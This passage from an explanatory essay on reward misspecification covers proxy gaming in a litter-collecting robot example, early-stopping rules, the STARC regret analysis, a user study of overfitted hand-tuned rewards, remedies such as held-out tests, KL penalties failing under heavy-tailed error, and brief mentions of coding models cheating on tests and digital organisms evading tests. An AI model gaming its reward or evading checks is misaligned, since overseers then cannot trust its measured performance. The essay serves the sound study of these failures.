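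The sides often represent limited time or energy. Suppose a robot has 100 minutes to collect litter. A bottle takes two minutes and a can takes one. The designer cares only about bottles, but the reward function gives 1 point per bottle and 0.8 per can.

| Stage of training | Bottles | Cans | Points under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot first uses all its time | 36 | 28 | 58.4 |
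| End | 0 | 100 | 80 |

While the robot still has spare time, it learns to collect more bottles and cans. Once that time is used up, giving up one bottle frees enough time for two cans, which raises the proxy by 0.6 points. Training continues to raise the proxy until the robot collects no bottles. An outer loop that chose agents by their proxy points would also select the one that collects only cans.

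This picture suggests when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy R and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where the change in behaviour is the distance between successive policies and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the proxy's rewards, after removing any part that cannot affect which policy is better. In the litter example, the angle is about 39 degrees and the right-hand side comes to 0.80. The left-hand side is 1.28 while the robot has spare time and 0.27 afterwards, so the rule stops training at 36 bottles. A robot trained on the true reward would collect 50.

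In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it also lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule has to prevent a fall under every possible true reward function within the angle θ, so it often stops when further training would have helped. If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which would reintroduce human judgement into the evaluation.

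### Small errors and large regret

Checking a reward function on a large set of recorded examples does not ensure that it will work in training, as Skalse and colleagues explain in their paper on STARC. A good result shows only that the reward function is accurate for the kind of behaviour in the recordings. Training changes the agent's behaviour, which may lead it into situations where the reward function is wrong.

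A reward function with a small average error can still lead to a very bad policy. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, and the true reward is 1 per step in one room and 0 in the others. A program learns a reward function from recordings that visit every room equally often. It gets 999 rooms right but gives 2 points per step in a room that should give 0. The average error is only 0.002 per step, yet the best policy under the learned function is to go to the faulty room and stay there, which loses practically all of the intended return. Halving the mistake would reduce the average error to 0.001, but two rooms would then be tied at 1 point, and the agent could still choose the wrong one.

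Average error weights all the rooms equally, but training leads the agent to the room with the largest overestimate. Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward failed in the same way.

Selecting candidates by their score makes the score less reliable. If a search tests a thousand learned reward functions on the same recordings and keeps the most accurate, it favours functions whose faults lie outside the recordings. Regret is bounded only if the test covers the situations training could lead the agent into, or if the measure accounts for the whole environment, as STARC does.

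### Experts who tuned rewards by hand

People who design rewards by trial and error also search through candidates, so the user study by Booth and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when someone picks the best of a few. The 30 participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for the hungry-thirsty task. They had to train at least three agents, and those whose final agents ranked in the top ten would receive a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, but many struggled, so the rest worked on a four-by-four grid.

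Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. The researchers then trained new agents on all of these functions with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, a reward function the participant had abandoned led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes. Of 22 participants, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The 22 exclude eight participants who had tried only one reward function or had submitted one that failed even in the easiest layouts. One participant abandoned a reward function that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that led to about 1,000.

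The study also shows that whether a reward function encodes the task correctly can depend on the test environment. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions encoded the task correctly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant's function worked in the first layout, but in the second the best policy under it was to stay hungry and keep drinking. A designer given only the easier layout would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

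Overfitting is not quite a fair criticism of the participants, because their bonus depended on how well their reward function worked with their own algorithm and settings. They had no incentive to find one that worked with others. The bounded-agent account also holds that a reward function should suit its learner. The result is mainly a warning to people who want to reuse a reward function or publish one as a benchmark for comparing algorithms. Booth and colleagues studied only one small task, and acknowledge that other tasks might give different results.

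The paper's computer experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to human designers. Across the 107 reward functions, the correlation between the rankings under two learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained with one of the reward functions spent at least 86,000 steps in total without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but at most about 20,000 when it was 0.99. An automatic search that scores every candidate with a single learner is likely to find reward functions that suit that learner.

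### How well the remedies work

The most direct way to reduce the effect of luck is to train several agents on each candidate and average their scores. Using two or more measures of quality can help in the same way, as long as their errors differ. The next table extends the example of 16 candidates.

| How the search scores each candidate | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one measure | 2.50 | 1.25 |
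| Average of four runs, all error due to luck | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Average of four runs, half the error variance due to a flaw in the measure | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Average of two measures with independent errors | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| Average of two measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 | 2.43 | 1.28 |

Training each candidate four times reduces the effect of luck, but it takes four times as much compute and doesn't correct a flaw that appears in every run. If the simulator throws an agent a thousand kilometres each time, averaging only makes us more certain of the wrong answer. With a budget of 16 runs, it is better to train many candidates once, then retrain the leading few with new seeds and choose between them on the new results. If four candidates were trained four times each, the winner's true quality would average only 0.92. Retraining matters for systems such as LEARN-Opt, whose results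 vary widely between runs.

A second measure adds little if it makes the same errors as the first. Two judge models from the same company may be like the last row of the table, while a judge model and a simulator's success test should be closer to the row above it. The calculation also assumes normally distributed errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error can still determine which candidate wins when a sound measure is averaged with a faulty one, so requiring candidates to pass both is safer.

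New environments and new learners can reveal faults that repetition misses. The difference between 83% and 47% in Booth and colleagues' study came entirely from moving the food and water. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues criticise the usual practice of judging a learned reward function by the agent trained alongside it. Some of these functions cannot train a new agent from scratch, and the usual test may not detect this. Gleave and colleagues had found two such functions in their maze. Training a fresh agent is therefore the minimum test for anyone who intends to reuse a reward function. Training with a different algorithm is a stricter test, but failing it doesn't matter if the reward function will only be used with the original algorithm.

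The evidence for stopping early is mixed. Karwowski and colleagues' rule works when the designer has a reliable limit on how wrong the proxy is, but it gives up a lot of reward, and in about four-fifths of their experiments the true reward did not fall anyway. They tested the rule for deciding when to stop training a single agent, not when to stop adding candidates to a search. If errors are random, independent and light-tailed, the only reason to stop a search early is to save compute. If they are heavy-tailed, a small search may be safer than a large one.

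Developers of language models often use a gentler restraint, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward has heavy-tailed error. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a mistaken reward of 1,000,000 once in a billion attempts. Giving that answer once in 100,000 attempts instead adds about 10 to the average reward. The standard measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rises by less than 0.0001 because the model behaves as before in nearly every case. The penalty is therefore tiny, even though the higher reward reflects no improvement.

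The clearest check on the final result is a measure that the search never used. Such checks showed that Lee and colleagues' basketball agents had failed, and confirmed that the agents Hazra and colleagues selected by human preference had improved. Li and colleagues could have run a similar check in the power-grid task by choosing reward functions on eight of the scenarios and reporting results on the other eight.

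Such a measure stays independent only while nobody uses it to select candidates. If a team runs ten searches and publishes the one that does best on the reserved test, its score on that test will be too high as well. The same happens more slowly when designers read the results, change the system and test again. A reserved test that decided which reward functions survive would come under the same pressure as the tests that Ofria's digital organisms evolved to evade. The Qwen team, which measured cheating by coding models in *The Verification Horizon*, concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the models improve. A long-running search will therefore need new tests from time to time, and someone has to decide what they should measure.
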